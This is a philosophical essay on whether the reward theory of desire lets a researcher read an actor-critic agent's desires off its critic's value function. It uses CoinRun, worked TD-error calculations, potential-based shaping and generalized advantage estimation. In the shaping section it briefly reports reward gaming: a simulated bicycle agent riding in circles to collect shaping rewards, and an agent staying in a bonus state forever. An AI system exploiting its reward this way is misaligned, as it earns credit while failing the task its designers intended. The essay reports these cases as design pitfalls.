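# Reading the content of an agent's desires from its critic's value function

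## How an actor-critic agent learns, and what the reward theory of desire says

According to reward theories of desire, wanting something consists in representations of it playing a certain role in reward learning. Actor-critic agents are computer programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. One part, the actor, picks actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Philosophers devised the theories for people and other animals, but if the theories also apply to these programs, a researcher should be able to find out what a trained agent desires by examining whatever plays that role in its learning.

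The content of a desire is the state of affairs that would satisfy it. Contents are usually more specific than the nouns people use to report them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Having a cup in front of her, drinking it soon, and drinking it someday are different states of affairs, and only one of them is what Nora wants, presumably drinking a cup soon. The entry treats an owl that wants a vole in the same way, though an owl can't tell anyone which state of affairs it has in mind. If a program supposedly wants "the coin", someone has to work out whether that desire would be satisfied by touching the coin, seeing it, or standing in the sort of place where coins usually are.

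### The reward theory

According to the most widely held theory of desire, to desire P is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring P about. According to another, it is to be disposed to take pleasure in P seeming true. Timothy Schroeder rejected both in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Nomy Arpaly developed his alternative, the reward theory of desire, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their view, to desire P is to use representations of P, whether perceptions or thoughts, to drive reward-based learning. In reward-based learning, an outcome better than expected strengthens the dispositions that led to it, and an outcome worse than expected weakens them.

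"Reward" has several meanings here. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person gets for effort or merit. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) explains that Arpaly and Schroeder use the word for anything that triggers the right kind of learning, whether or not anybody worked for it. Engineers use it for a number that training software passes to a program at each step. A reviewer of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that Schroeder conflates the ordinary sense with the psychologist's. One can argue that learning theory reveals what desire is, because it reveals what reward is and reward is getting something one desires. But this argument works only if "reward" means the same thing in both premises.

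The complaint seems fair, but Schroeder has another argument that depends less on the word. He holds that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the actions, the pleasures and some of the patterns of thought and attention that people associate with desire. The output of this system is a learning signal. Schroeder treats "desire" as a name for whatever causes these familiar effects, much as "water" turned out to name H2O, and concludes that desires are part of this learning system.

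On this theory, a desire is a standing state rather than a momentary burst of activity in the reward system, because people go on wanting things while they are asleep or under anesthetic. Schroeder, as quoted by Pober, says that to desire something is "to be so organized that tokened representations" of it, if they occur, contribute to producing reward signals. (A tokened representation is one that is currently active.) Pober compares this to a light bulb and its switch, which stay connected when the light is off. In an artificial network, the nearest counterpart to such an organization would be the trained weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one unit affects another.

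Arpaly and Schroeder's formula is that to have an intrinsic desire for P is "to constitute P as a reward". The verb "constitute" matters because, as Tan stresses in *Can machines have desires?*, nothing is a reward by itself; it is a reward to someone who takes a favorable stance toward it. If Yuko surprises her girlfriend with tickets to hike the Inca Trail, but her girlfriend secretly dreads long spells in the heat, Yuko has tried to reward her and failed, because giving someone a thing does not make it a reward in the sense the theory needs.

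### Where the theory came from, and what it leaves out

The idea goes back to the fifth chapter of Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which tries to explain how an internal state comes to control a movement. Suppose an animal has an internal state that indicates some condition in its surroundings, and a movement it makes while in that state brings about a result R. If R tends to make the state produce that movement in future, the animal has what Dretske calls a pure desire for R. In Ludwig's summary (*Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, 1993), the desire is that tendency.

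Dretske's account already gives a rule for the content of a desire, which is whatever does the reinforcing. But Dretske did not offer a complete theory of desire, and his account requires that the learning end in a movement. That requirement may be why Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, place him among the philosophers who think desire is essentially a motivational state. Schroeder kept the tie between content and reinforcement but dropped the movement requirement.

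One reason to drop it comes from a 2001 study by Bao, Chan and Merzenich, which Tan describes. Rats heard a tone and then received stimulation of the dopamine-releasing regions of the midbrain. Connections in their auditory cortex reorganized so that it processed that tone better. When the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there, no reorganization followed. So the signal that ordinarily reinforces behavior can also train hearing, with no behavior involved.

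Galen Strawson's thought experiment about the Weather Watchers offers similar support. These creatures cannot move, but they feel delight at some kinds of weather and despair at others. They seem to want sunshine, yet they have no disposition to do anything about it. Because they have feelings, they are not evidence against a pleasure-based theory of desire, and Strawson used such creatures to support one. Tan's case against such a theory rests partly on a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues of hospitalized heroin addicts, who would press a lever three thousand times within forty-five minutes for as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine. They did not enjoy a dose of that size, and in a separate study they rated it worthless, but they would not do the same work for saline. This separates reward from felt pleasure but not from action, since the lever-pressing is the evidence that the dose was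 a reward.

Schroeder's theory implies that a creature could want something while neither moving nor feeling, which is an extrapolation, since no single case shows such a creature. An organism could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or doing anything about the weather, provided it could represent sunny days and learn in the right way. Roughly for this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rates learning-based theories as having the least a priori credibility of all those it surveys. Arpaly and Schroeder accept the consequence, holding that desires "contingently but commonly" cause impulses to act. This makes it easier to argue that a computer program has desires, because it is enough to show that the program represents things and that its representations drive its learning, without showing that it feels anything. Tan argues on that basis that actor-critic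 agents can have desires.

### Intrinsic, instrumental and realizer desires

The theory covers only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things wanted at least in part for their own sake. An instrumental desire is for a means to something else, like wanting to catch a bus in order to get to work. A realizer desire is for something that would count as an instance of what one intrinsically wants. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who would like to yell at a drunken reveler outside the window but wants not to act on that urge. If the person worries that the reveler will throw rocks at the window, the desire to hold back is instrumental. If the person intrinsically wants to be civil and tolerant, the desire to hold back is a realizer desire, because holding back is an instance of civility.

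Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the subject for philosophers, quotes Schroeder as saying that the reward theory of desire is not meant to explain what instrumental desire is. This limit makes it harder to read the contents of desires off a learning signal. In one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, which Pober retells, an inexperienced dancer named Juan makes a matching step backward, his partner smiles, and the smile causes his brain to release a positive learning signal. But it is plausible that Juan's desire for his partner to smile is only a realizer desire, and that he intrinsically wants something the smile signifies, such as approval. So the event that triggers learning can differ from the content of the underlying desire, even in an example chosen to make the theory look natural.

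According to its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Three Faces of Desire* argues late in the book that desires for food are merely instrumental, because they rise and fall with appetite. The intrinsic desires behind them are supposed to be unconscious desires for bodily balance, with blood sugar and salt near their set-points. The reviewer rightly thought it a stretch to say that this balance is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. The example is also a warning that the contents found by examining learning machinery may not match those an observer would guess from behavior.

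### One update of an actor-critic agent

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers at OpenAI built to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. The software generates each level with its own layout, length and background. The agent starts at the left and has to jump over pits and get past enemies. In training, a coin sits at the right-hand end of every level. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level. Falling into a pit or hitting an enemy also ends the level. The agent gets no other reward.

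At each moment the agent receives an observation, one frame of the game as a small grid of colored pixels. A stack of network layers called the encoder turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers. A feature is a property of the frame, such as whether a coin is in view, that these numbers track and the rest of the network can use. Features develop during training because they help the network produce better outputs. Nobody labels them or chooses them in advance.

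The critic takes the features and computes a single number, V(s), where s is the present observation. V(s) estimates the sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step until it arrives. If γ is 0.99, a coin worth 10 that is fifty steps away contributes 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6, to V(s). The estimate also depends on how the agent currently behaves. A frame close to the coin has a low value if the agent always jumps into the last pit before reaching it.

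Value is therefore different from reward. Haas gives the example of making coffee: drinking it may be the only rewarding part of the morning, but grinding the beans has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee. Similarly, running right across an empty stretch of CoinRun brings no reward itself but has a high expected value because it leads to reward.

From its own copy of the features, or from the same ones, the actor computes a probability for each available action. The program draws an action according to those probabilities and sends it to the game. The game moves everything forward one step and returns two things, a new observation s' and a reward number r. The critic then computes V(s') for the new observation, and the program calculates the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

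δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The first two terms form a revised estimate, made one step later with slightly more information, and the last term is the old estimate. Haas illustrates this with weather forecasts. Someone who predicts on Monday that Saturday has a 90% chance of rain could wait until Saturday to check the prediction. A temporal-difference learner updates without waiting. If Tuesday's forecast for Saturday is only 60%, Monday's was probably too high, and the learner lowers it immediately.

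Some made-up numbers help. Suppose the critic uses just two features, one that is active when a coin is in view and one that measures how much open ground lies ahead, and computes

V = 4 × (coin in view) + 2 × (open ground) + 1.

The agent stands at the edge of a pit with the coin visible on the far side. The coin feature is at 1 and the open-ground feature at 0.5, so V(s) is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The actor gives a probability of 0.6 to jumping and, to keep things simple, 0.4 to its only alternative, waiting. The agent jumps and lands on the other side. The coin is still in view, open ground is now at 1, and V(s') is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The agent has not touched the coin, so r is 0. The TD error is

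δ = 0 + 0.99 × 7 − 6 = 0.93.

A positive error means that things have gone better than the critic's estimate implied, and both parts of the agent change in response. In the critic, each weight moves in proportion to the error and to how active its feature was in the old observation, while the program holds the revised estimate fixed as a target. With a learning rate of 0.1, the coin weight rises by 0.1 × 0.93 × 1 and the open-ground weight by half as much. In the actor, the same error scales a push toward the action just taken. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities, one update produces these changes:

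| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "coin in view" | 4 | 4.093 |
| Weight on "open ground" | 2 | 2.047 |
| Constant | 1 | 1.093 |
| V(s) at the edge of the pit | 6 | 6.21 |
| Probability of jumping there | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The coin feature gets twice the credit of the open-ground feature here, although the coin was in view both before and after the jump, while the open ground changed. The rule assigns credit according to which features were active when the estimate fell short, whether or not they contributed to the improvement.

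If the agent had fallen into the pit, the level would have ended, leaving no future reward to estimate. The error would have been 0 + 0 − 6 = −6, and the agent would have become less likely to jump at that spot. When the agent touches the coin, r is 10 and there is again no future reward to estimate. If the critic's estimate just before was 8.5, the error is 10 + 0 − 8.5 = 1.5. As training continues and that estimate approaches 10, the error shrinks toward zero.

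Real networks have many more features and adjust the encoder as well as the last layer of weights. Common algorithms also average over large batches of steps and combine TD errors from many successive moments, but the components are the same. Tan's description of an actor-critic agent balancing a pole on a cart is simpler. It defines the error as r − V, the actual reward minus the expected one, with no estimate for the next state. This is adequate as a sketch for a task with feedback after every move. In CoinRun, it would make the critic nearly useless, because r is 0 on every step but the last, so the critic would learn to output 0 almost everywhere.

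Designers also have to decide whether the actor and the critic share an encoder. If they do, training on both the actor's and the critic's errors shapes its features. Some features may then be present only because the actor uses them, so finding a feature in the encoder does not establish that V depends on it. If the encoders are separate, training shapes the critic's features only for estimating value. The actor may then represent things that the critic does not, and vice versa.

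### Where the agent's representations enter the learning signal

Brains and game-playing programs differ in where the reward comes from. In a chapter of the Lauria and Deonna volume, Schroeder describes the brain's reward system as computing the difference between actual and expected reward, as the TD error does, but the brain has to work out both quantities for itself. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, appears to calculate actual reward from activity in the parts of the cortex that handle perception and thought. A person's representation of a new book on the desk therefore helps cause the reward signal that follows. Haas makes the general point by citing Juechems and Summerfield, who observe that no outside party awards points to an animal for its actions. The taste of an apple, for example, is a sensory observation, and the animal has to assign it a value.

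In CoinRun, the game software computes the reward. It checks whether the agent's position overlaps the coin's and, if so, sends the agent the number 10. The agent's encoder plays no part in this. If someone blanked out the screen, the agent would still receive 10 whenever it happened to touch the coin, even if nothing inside it represented a coin. Some agents compute part of their own reward, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but the standard setup doesn't include this. Its reward term, r in the TD error, depends only on facts about the game that the designers chose.

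This is awkward for a theory on which desiring P means using representations of P to drive learning. The obvious place to look for the agent's rewards is r, but none of the agent's representations contribute to r. The actor's representations affect which situations come up, and so which errors occur, but they are not used to calculate the error. The remaining terms in that calculation are the value estimates V(s') and V(s), which both depend on features. At the edge of the pit, r was 0, and the whole error of 0.93 came from the critic's responses to two successive frames. The same holds for every step of a level except the one on which the agent touches the coin.

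So if any of the agent's representations drive its reward learning, they do so through the value function. Whether that is enough for desire is disputed, since Arpaly and Schroeder tie desires to reward received and Pober ties them to reward predicted. But the critic's features are the only candidates in the standard setup, so using the reward theory to say what a CoinRun agent desires has to start with identifying those features.

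## Choosing the signal whose triggers fix the content

To find desires in reward learning, one first has to decide which quantity in the learning counts, because different features affect different quantities. The jump over the pit in the worked example is a case in point. When the agent lands, the features contribute these amounts:

| Feature | To the reward r | To the new value V(s') | To the TD error |
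|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in view | 0 | 4 | −0.04 |
| Open ground | 0 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Constant | 0 | 1 | −0.01 |
| Total | 0 | 7 | 0.93 |

The coin contributes most to the value estimate. Nearly all of the TD error comes from the open ground, because the coin was also visible before the jump and its two contributions almost cancel (0.99 × 4 − 4). Neither contributes to r, because the game gave no reward for landing.

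Neither version of the reward theory identifies desire with the prediction error itself, which would be a poor candidate. Once an agent predicts accurately, touching the coin produces no error, so a desire that consisted in producing errors would vanish just as the agent became reliable at getting the coin. The error also has two kinds of trigger, and the dispute is over which should fix a desire's content. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the brain's dopamine signal responds both to unpredicted reward in the present and to newly predicted reward in the future.

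### Reward received or reward predicted

On the received-reward version, desiring P means that the reward system treats P as a reward when P arrives. On the predicted-reward version, it means that the system expects beforehand that P will be rewarding. Pober motivates the second version with two examples. Marge has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the thought of them. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one as an adult, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet.

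Marge's reward system received more reward from frog legs than it had predicted, and Homer's received less from a Milky Way than it had predicted. Pober thinks that Marge acquired her desire for frog legs at the party and that Homer wanted the bar until he bit into it. This conflicts with the view that received reward fixes desire, which implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood.

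Pober also gives the best reply to these cases. Perhaps Marge always desired things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs were among them. Perhaps Homer desired a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Both would then be mistaken about what they want, as people often are. The reply is coherent, but it makes contents harder to find because it replaces the obvious object with a more general one, and a single good meal can't show which general object is the right one. Marge's response fits a desire for things that taste like chicken and a desire for tender meat equally well.

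The experimental evidence comes from a 1992 study by Schultz and colleagues. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first they pressed erratically, and their dopamine activity rose when the juice came. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the activity rose when the light blinked and no longer when the juice came. By then the juice was still a reward but no longer a surprise, and the light was the first sign that it was coming.

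Even the early response came when the monkeys received the juice, before they drank it. Pober suggests that the sight of juice was already a cue because they had tasted it before. The yellow skin of a banana works the same way for an animal that has eaten bananas.

Pober uses this structure to define a desire for P as the reward system's standing readiness to produce a learning signal from representations of Q, where Q is a cue for P. The monkey desires juice, even though its reward system responds to the light. Pober requires the animal's brain to associate Q with P, since otherwise nothing would make a response to Q a desire for P. This excludes only rewards without any cue, like frog legs before Marge tried them. The expectation must also belong to the reward system. Marge's conviction that she would hate the dish doesn't count because it was an ordinary belief, but Homer's watering mouth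 was a sign of the right kind of expectation. This requirement helps the case that programs can have desires, because a critic can predict reward without having beliefs.

Pober's main argument is that received reward comes too late to cause action. Desires move us to get things we don't have yet, but received reward registers only when the thing arrives. Predicted reward rises as soon as a cue appears, so the momentary desires that produce action must be activations of the predicted-reward system. A standing desire is the organization that such an activation switches on, so it must belong to the same system.

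A defender of the received-reward version could dispute the last step, because past rewards strengthen dispositions that can cause later actions without a prediction. The argument also doesn't fit an actor-critic program well. The critic computes V before the agent acts, but the actor calculates its probabilities without using V, so V doesn't cause the action. If a researcher deleted the critic after training, the agent would play exactly as before. V affects what the agent does in later frames only through the updates.

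The choice of version changes the strength of a desire as well as its object. Addictive drugs make the reward system persistently overestimate the reward to come. Arpaly and Schroeder think we judge someone who leaves their children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine a little less harshly than someone who does it to watch a football match. They think this is because the addict desires the drug less than the behavior suggests. If predicted reward constitutes desire, as Pober holds, the addict has a very strong desire and this excuse fails. A critic that overestimates the value of a situation would likewise strengthen the agent's desire on Pober's version but not on the other.

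### Whether a prediction can be a desire

Arpaly and Schroeder rejected the predicted-reward version because predictions are true or false and desires are neither, an objection Pober quotes. If someone wants sun tomorrow and it rains, the desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken. Received reward avoids this problem, in their view, because the amount the system registers just is the amount of reward the animal gets, so it can't be mistaken.

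Pober's reply relies on Bence Nanay's distinction between what a representation describes and what its owner should do with it. Suppose someone both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. Both states describe the same weather, accurately or not. If tomorrow turns out gray, the person should drop the belief. If the person had a weather machine, the desire would be a reason to switch it on. The two states differ in how they should be used, so a state with the content of a prediction can still be a desire. Schroeder's own theory makes this easier to accept, because it gives desires their contents through the same capacities that give perceptions and beliefs theirs.

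Pober and Carruthers both think that desires can be correct or incorrect. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that a desire represents an option's value to the organism and can misrepresent it. On his account, though, pleasure does the representing, and a critic presumably lacks pleasure.

The reply seems right about the general point, but it doesn't show that a critic's estimate is used as a desire. The agent corrects V when events contradict it, as one would correct a belief. Changing the actor looks more like pursuing something, but not the state of affairs that V predicts. If the estimate is 6, the updates favor whatever turned out better than 6, rather than futures worth 6. So a critic's estimate may be a desire despite being a prediction, but its content can't simply be that the prediction comes true.

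### One number for every prospect

Pober's definition needs a P as well as a Q, but a standard critic outputs a single number, which gives an amount of reward without specifying its source. An estimate of about 6 could come from a coin worth 10 fifty steps away or a prize worth 6 one step away. The critic's features may well include a representation of the coin, but open ground can raise V without any connection to that representation. In the worked example, a weight of 2 connects "open ground" directly to the output.

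A 1989 experiment by Berridge and Schulkin shows what a richer connection would look like. As Dayan recounts in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, they gave rats sugar and salt solutions, one with a bitter flavor and the other with a sour one. They then induced a strong need for salt, for the first time in the rats' lives, and offered both flavors in plain water. The rats preferred the flavor that had accompanied salt. Because the test contained no salt, the rats could not have learned during it that the flavor had become more valuable. They must have associated the flavor with salt itself, not just with some degree of goodness.

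A standard value learner would fail this test. As Dayan notes, it could represent the lack of salt as part of its present situation, but the lack would change its behavior only through further learning. Similarly, if the designers made coins worth −10, a CoinRun critic would keep adding 4 for a visible coin until new prediction errors lowered that weight. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the rats could sense their need for salt and nothing on the screen would signal the new rule. But even an on-screen signal would make no reliable difference unless training had already taught the critic how to respond to it.

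Other designs come closer to meeting Pober's condition. The successor representation, which Dayan discusses, predicts which situations the agent will later visit and keeps those predictions separate from the value of each situation. In such an agent, a cue would be linked to a particular outcome, much as the flavor was linked to salt. So machines can meet the condition, but a critic's single output is not enough to meet it.

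If the association has to be inside the agent, a CoinRun agent may have no desire for the coin or anything else, unless someone finds that association among its features. If the history of training can supply the association instead, the agent may have a desire, but its content remains unsettled until a theory of content picks out P.

A third possibility comes from de Font-Reaulx (2026), who argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that an animal's reward signals are evidence about one underlying quantity, "basic value", and that every motivational state aims at tracking it. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward r is both the training signal and the target. For CoinRun, this view suggests that the agent wants reward and nothing more specific. That content is determinate, but it would be the same for every agent of this kind, and learning which features the critic uses would tell us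 nothing about it.

### What the errors add up to

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that critic features constitute anything as a reward. Suppose an episode runs from s₀ to an ending with no future reward, so that the final value is zero. Adding up the discounted TD errors gives

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V(s₀).

Every value estimate between the first and the last appears twice on the left side of the equation. It is added when the agent arrives in a state and subtracted, with the same discount, when the agent leaves. These intermediate estimates therefore cancel, leaving the actual rewards minus the starting estimate.

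Suppose a two-step episode has γ = 1, rewards of 0 and then 10, and values of 4 and then 7. The critic then acquires a feature that raises the second value by 2.

| Second value | First error | Second error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 + 7 − 4 = 3 | 10 + 0 − 7 = 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 + 9 − 4 = 5 | 10 + 0 − 9 = 1 | 6 |

The feature makes arriving in the second state look better by 2 and what follows look worse by 2, so it moves part of the learning signal earlier without adding any reward. Raising the first value by 2 would reduce the sum to 4, but that estimate is in place before the agent acts, so it can't favor one action over another.

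The same thing happened to the monkeys. Say the juice is worth 10 and the light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value beforehand stays near 0. Before learning, the error is 0 at the light and 10 at the juice. After learning, it is 10 at the light and 0 at the juice. The total is still 10, and all of it still comes from the juice.

A feature that stays active throughout a level has even less effect on the errors. If it adds 3 to every estimate, then with γ = 0.99 it changes the error on an ordinary step by only 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, make a related point about Procgen, the set of sixteen games that includes CoinRun. They expect the advantage (how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior) to vary less with the number of steps remaining than the value does. A feature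 can therefore dominate V while barely affecting the signal that trains the actor.

### Rewards that cancel

Engineers call this pattern potential-based shaping. Shaping adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, but it can teach the agent the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm on a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

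In Klassen's simplified version, every move gives a reward of -1, and a move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back gives a net reward of 1, and the agent can repeat this forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

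F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move. In Klassen's example, a move backward now loses the 3 that the move forward gained, so going back and forth costs 2. Ng and colleagues proved that an agent with the extra rewards has the same optimal behavior as one without them. The proof works by subtracting Φ(s) from the long-run value of every action available in s. Since each action loses the same amount, the best one remains the best.

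Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that if the shaping potential is the critic's value function, the shaped reward r + γV(s') − V(s) is the TD error. So a critic feature contributes to learning as a shaping potential does.

A potential affects behavior very differently from a reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves among three states. In the first, nothing happens for a long time. The second gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent can stay there or move on. The third gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the first. Suppose the designers also give a reward of M/20 in the second state because it leads somewhere valuable. If M is large enough and the wait in the first state long enough, the agent does best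 under the modified reward by staying in the second state forever, which earns the lowest possible average true reward. A potential would not have this effect, because with γ = 1, staying put adds Φ − Φ = 0.

In CoinRun, an agent rewarded for every frame with a coin in view would have a reason to stand and look at the coin. The critic gives it no such reason, because if V is 7 and the agent stands still, the error on each step is 0.99 × 7 − 7 = −0.07. The agent learns to reach frames with a coin because the critic's estimate for them is high, but it gains nothing by staying in them.

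Another result suggests that the critic's contribution is better described as expectation. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that learn a value for each action in each state. One gets potential-based shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with its estimates raised by Φ. Given the same experiences, they make identical updates, and under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. Wiewiora proved this for Q-learning and extended it to some other methods, but not specifically to actor-critic networks. Where it holds, the same learning can be described with Φ as extra reward or as initial optimism. This fits Pober's version, on which desires are expectations, and counts against the idea that a feature becomes a reward by appearing in the formula.

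### How much of the critic reaches the actor

The cancellation is complete only over a whole episode. How much of it reaches the actor depends on how the program combines the errors. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues developed. It gives the action at time 0 the credit

Â₀ = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the credit is just the next TD error. At λ = 1, it is the whole discounted sum. In the two-step example, the first action gets this much credit:

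| λ | Second value 7 | Second value 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5.85 | 5.95 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

At λ = 1, the credit is the reward that actually followed minus V at the moment of acting. The critic therefore serves only as a baseline, a number subtracted regardless of which action the agent picks. A baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient, which is the average direction in which training moves the actor. At the edge of the pit, for example, the agent jumps with probability 0.6. The learning rule multiplies the credit by 0.4 after a jump and by −0.6 after a wait, and adds the result to the actor's score for jumping. Subtracting a baseline of 6 lowers that score by 2.4 on 60% of occasions and raises it by 3.6 on the other 40%. This gives an average decrease of 1.44 and an average increase of 1.44, which cancel. Schulman and colleagues show that the expected gradient stays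 the same however inaccurate the critic is.

A good baseline is still useful because it reduces the noise in individual updates, and without one, learning may be too slow to be practical. The noise can also change which experiences the agent has later. And if the actor and critic share an encoder, training the critic changes the features available to the actor. But at λ = 1, the critic's estimates don't, on average, push the policy toward any action over another.

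When λ is below 1, the critic's mistakes can affect which actions training reinforces. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting point, and at that setting a mistake confined to one frame has little effect, but a lasting mistake has much more. Suppose an action leads into a stretch of fifty frames, and the critic overestimates the value of each by 2. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, one such frame would add about 0.1 to the action's credit, but fifty would add about 1.6. Training would then push the actor toward that stretch even though it brings no extra reward.

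A feature can redirect learning only if it leads the critic to make errors. Schulman and colleagues show that λ < 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate. If V is exactly right for the agent's current behavior, the expected gradient is the same at every λ, so a feature that helps the critic predict correctly makes learning less noisy without redirecting it.

This counts against the idea that critic features constitute things as rewards. On the received-reward version, representations of P have to contribute to the reward signal when P arrives. The critic's features do add to the signal on arrival, but the program subtracts the same contribution on the next step. Only r is never subtracted, and in the standard setup the agent's representations don't help to compute it. The received-reward version therefore implies that the CoinRun agent desires nothing, unless its defenders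 drop the requirement that the agent's own representations contribute to the signal.

The predicted-reward version is unaffected, because it doesn't require the features to add reward. But at λ = 1, a researcher could swap in a critic that responds to different features without changing the actor's expected update. If the critic's features fixed the agent's desires by themselves, the swap would change those desires without changing what the agent was learning to do on average. A defender of Pober's version can avoid that result by tying both sets of features to the same P, such as touching the coin. The critic's output doesn't contain that P, so a theory of content has to supply it.

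## Choosing a theory that turns a triggering feature into a content

Suppose a researcher finds a unit in the CoinRun critic that activates when a coin comes on screen and raises V when active. This shows what triggers the unit, but not that the agent wants the coin. A desire is usually for something that hasn't happened yet. If the content of the agent's desire were whatever triggers the unit, the agent would have what it wanted as soon as the coin appeared, perhaps twenty steps before touching it.

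To get any further, the researcher has to know what the unit represents, which may not be a coin, and how that relates to what would satisfy the desire, since a desire's cue and its object can differ. The reward theory alone doesn't answer either question. In *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire*, Pearce (2016) describes a traditional view on which a desire that P is a state that represents P and plays the role characteristic of desire. The reward theory describes that role, but another theory has to explain why a state represents P rather than Q. Pearce rejects the traditional view and holds that to desire something is to represent it as rewarding. On Pearce's view, the critic's output would contribute to the content along with its features, but the researcher would still have to work out what the critic represents as rewarding.

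### The frog, the fly and the coin

Philosophers usually discuss this problem with the example of a frog catching a fly. Shea (2018) uses a simplified version in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Light reflected from a passing fly reaches the frog's retina, a cell fires, and the tongue shoots out toward a particular spot. The frog swallows the fly, digests it and is a little more likely to survive. The frog will also snap at a dark pellet on the end of a fine wire. What does the firing of the cell represent?

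One difficulty is deciding which link in a causal chain a feature represents. A fly-detecting neuron's firing correlates with the fly, the pattern of light on the retina, and the nutrition that follows. The same problem arises for the CoinRun agent's coin-detecting unit. The game software records the coin's position and draws yellow pixels there, which activate the unit. When the agent later touches the coin, it receives a reward of 10. The unit might represent the coin, the yellow pixels, or the coming reward.

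Grain is a separate difficulty, because several descriptions can be true of the same thing even at a single point in the chain. What is in front of the frog can be correctly described as a small dark object, a fly, a flying nutritious object or something worth eating. What is at the end of a CoinRun level can be correctly described as a coin, a collectible item, the only source of reward or the thing that completes the level.

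The disjunction problem is that any two candidates can be joined with "or" to make a third. The cell might represent a fly-or-pellet. In CoinRun training levels, the coin stands near the wall that closes off the right-hand end, so the two usually come into view together, and the unit might represent a coin-or-wall. Pearce describes as arguably the most popular approach to content the view that a state represents whatever it carries information about. On a crude version of this, where the best correlation wins, the disjunction always does at least as well as its parts. Say the unit is active in 100 frames, with these results:

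| What the frame shows | Number of frames |
|---|---|
| Coin | 92 |
| Wall | 95 |
| Both | 90 |
| Coin or wall | 97 |

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its members. A theory of content therefore needs some reason to prefer a candidate that correlates less well.

The theories below differ most over a critic with a unit that responds only to the wall. On the training levels, such a unit would predict reward about as well as one that responded to coins. It would take an experiment to find out whether a real CoinRun critic contains such a unit.

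### What did the reinforcing

Dretske's rule is that a desire is for whatever reinforces the behavior. Shea illustrates Dretske's wider account with an animal that learns to reach left or right for a peanut. An internal state correlates with the peanut's location, and because of that correlation, learning connects the state to the correct movement. Dretske calls the correlation a "structuring cause" because it explains how the animal acquired that connection. The internal state is about the peanut's location, while the desire is for the peanut, because getting the peanut reinforces the movement.

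On this theory, the agent desires to touch the coin, because the game's code rewards contact with the coin and never contact with the wall. This would be true even if the critic had only a wall unit. That is a disadvantage for a method meant to find desires in the critic, because two agents with the same rewards would have the same desire even if their critics were quite different.

The rule does less well on distance. Touching the coin strengthens behavior only because the software then sends a 10. If the designers made coins worthless and sent the 10 for some invisible event instead, the agent would learn from the 10 and not from touching coins. On a strict reading, Dretske's rule therefore makes the reward number the content. A looser reading counts anything that contributes to a positive TD error as a reinforcer. That gives the agent a desire for open ground, which accounted for nearly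 all of the error when the agent jumped the pit. Neither reading is absurd, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

Shea adds that Dretske's account applies straightforwardly only when learning connects a single internal state to behavior and that state already correlated with something in the world. A critic has many interacting features, which acquire their correlations during the same training that puts them to use.

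Jamie Whyte's *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991) offers a more careful rule, on which the satisfaction condition of a basic desire is what normally makes the desire go away and reinforces the behavior it caused. "Normally" excludes flukes, such as a bug that once gave a reward of 10 for hitting an enemy. The requirement that the desire go away works well for hunger, which stops when the animal has eaten but not when it has only smelled food.

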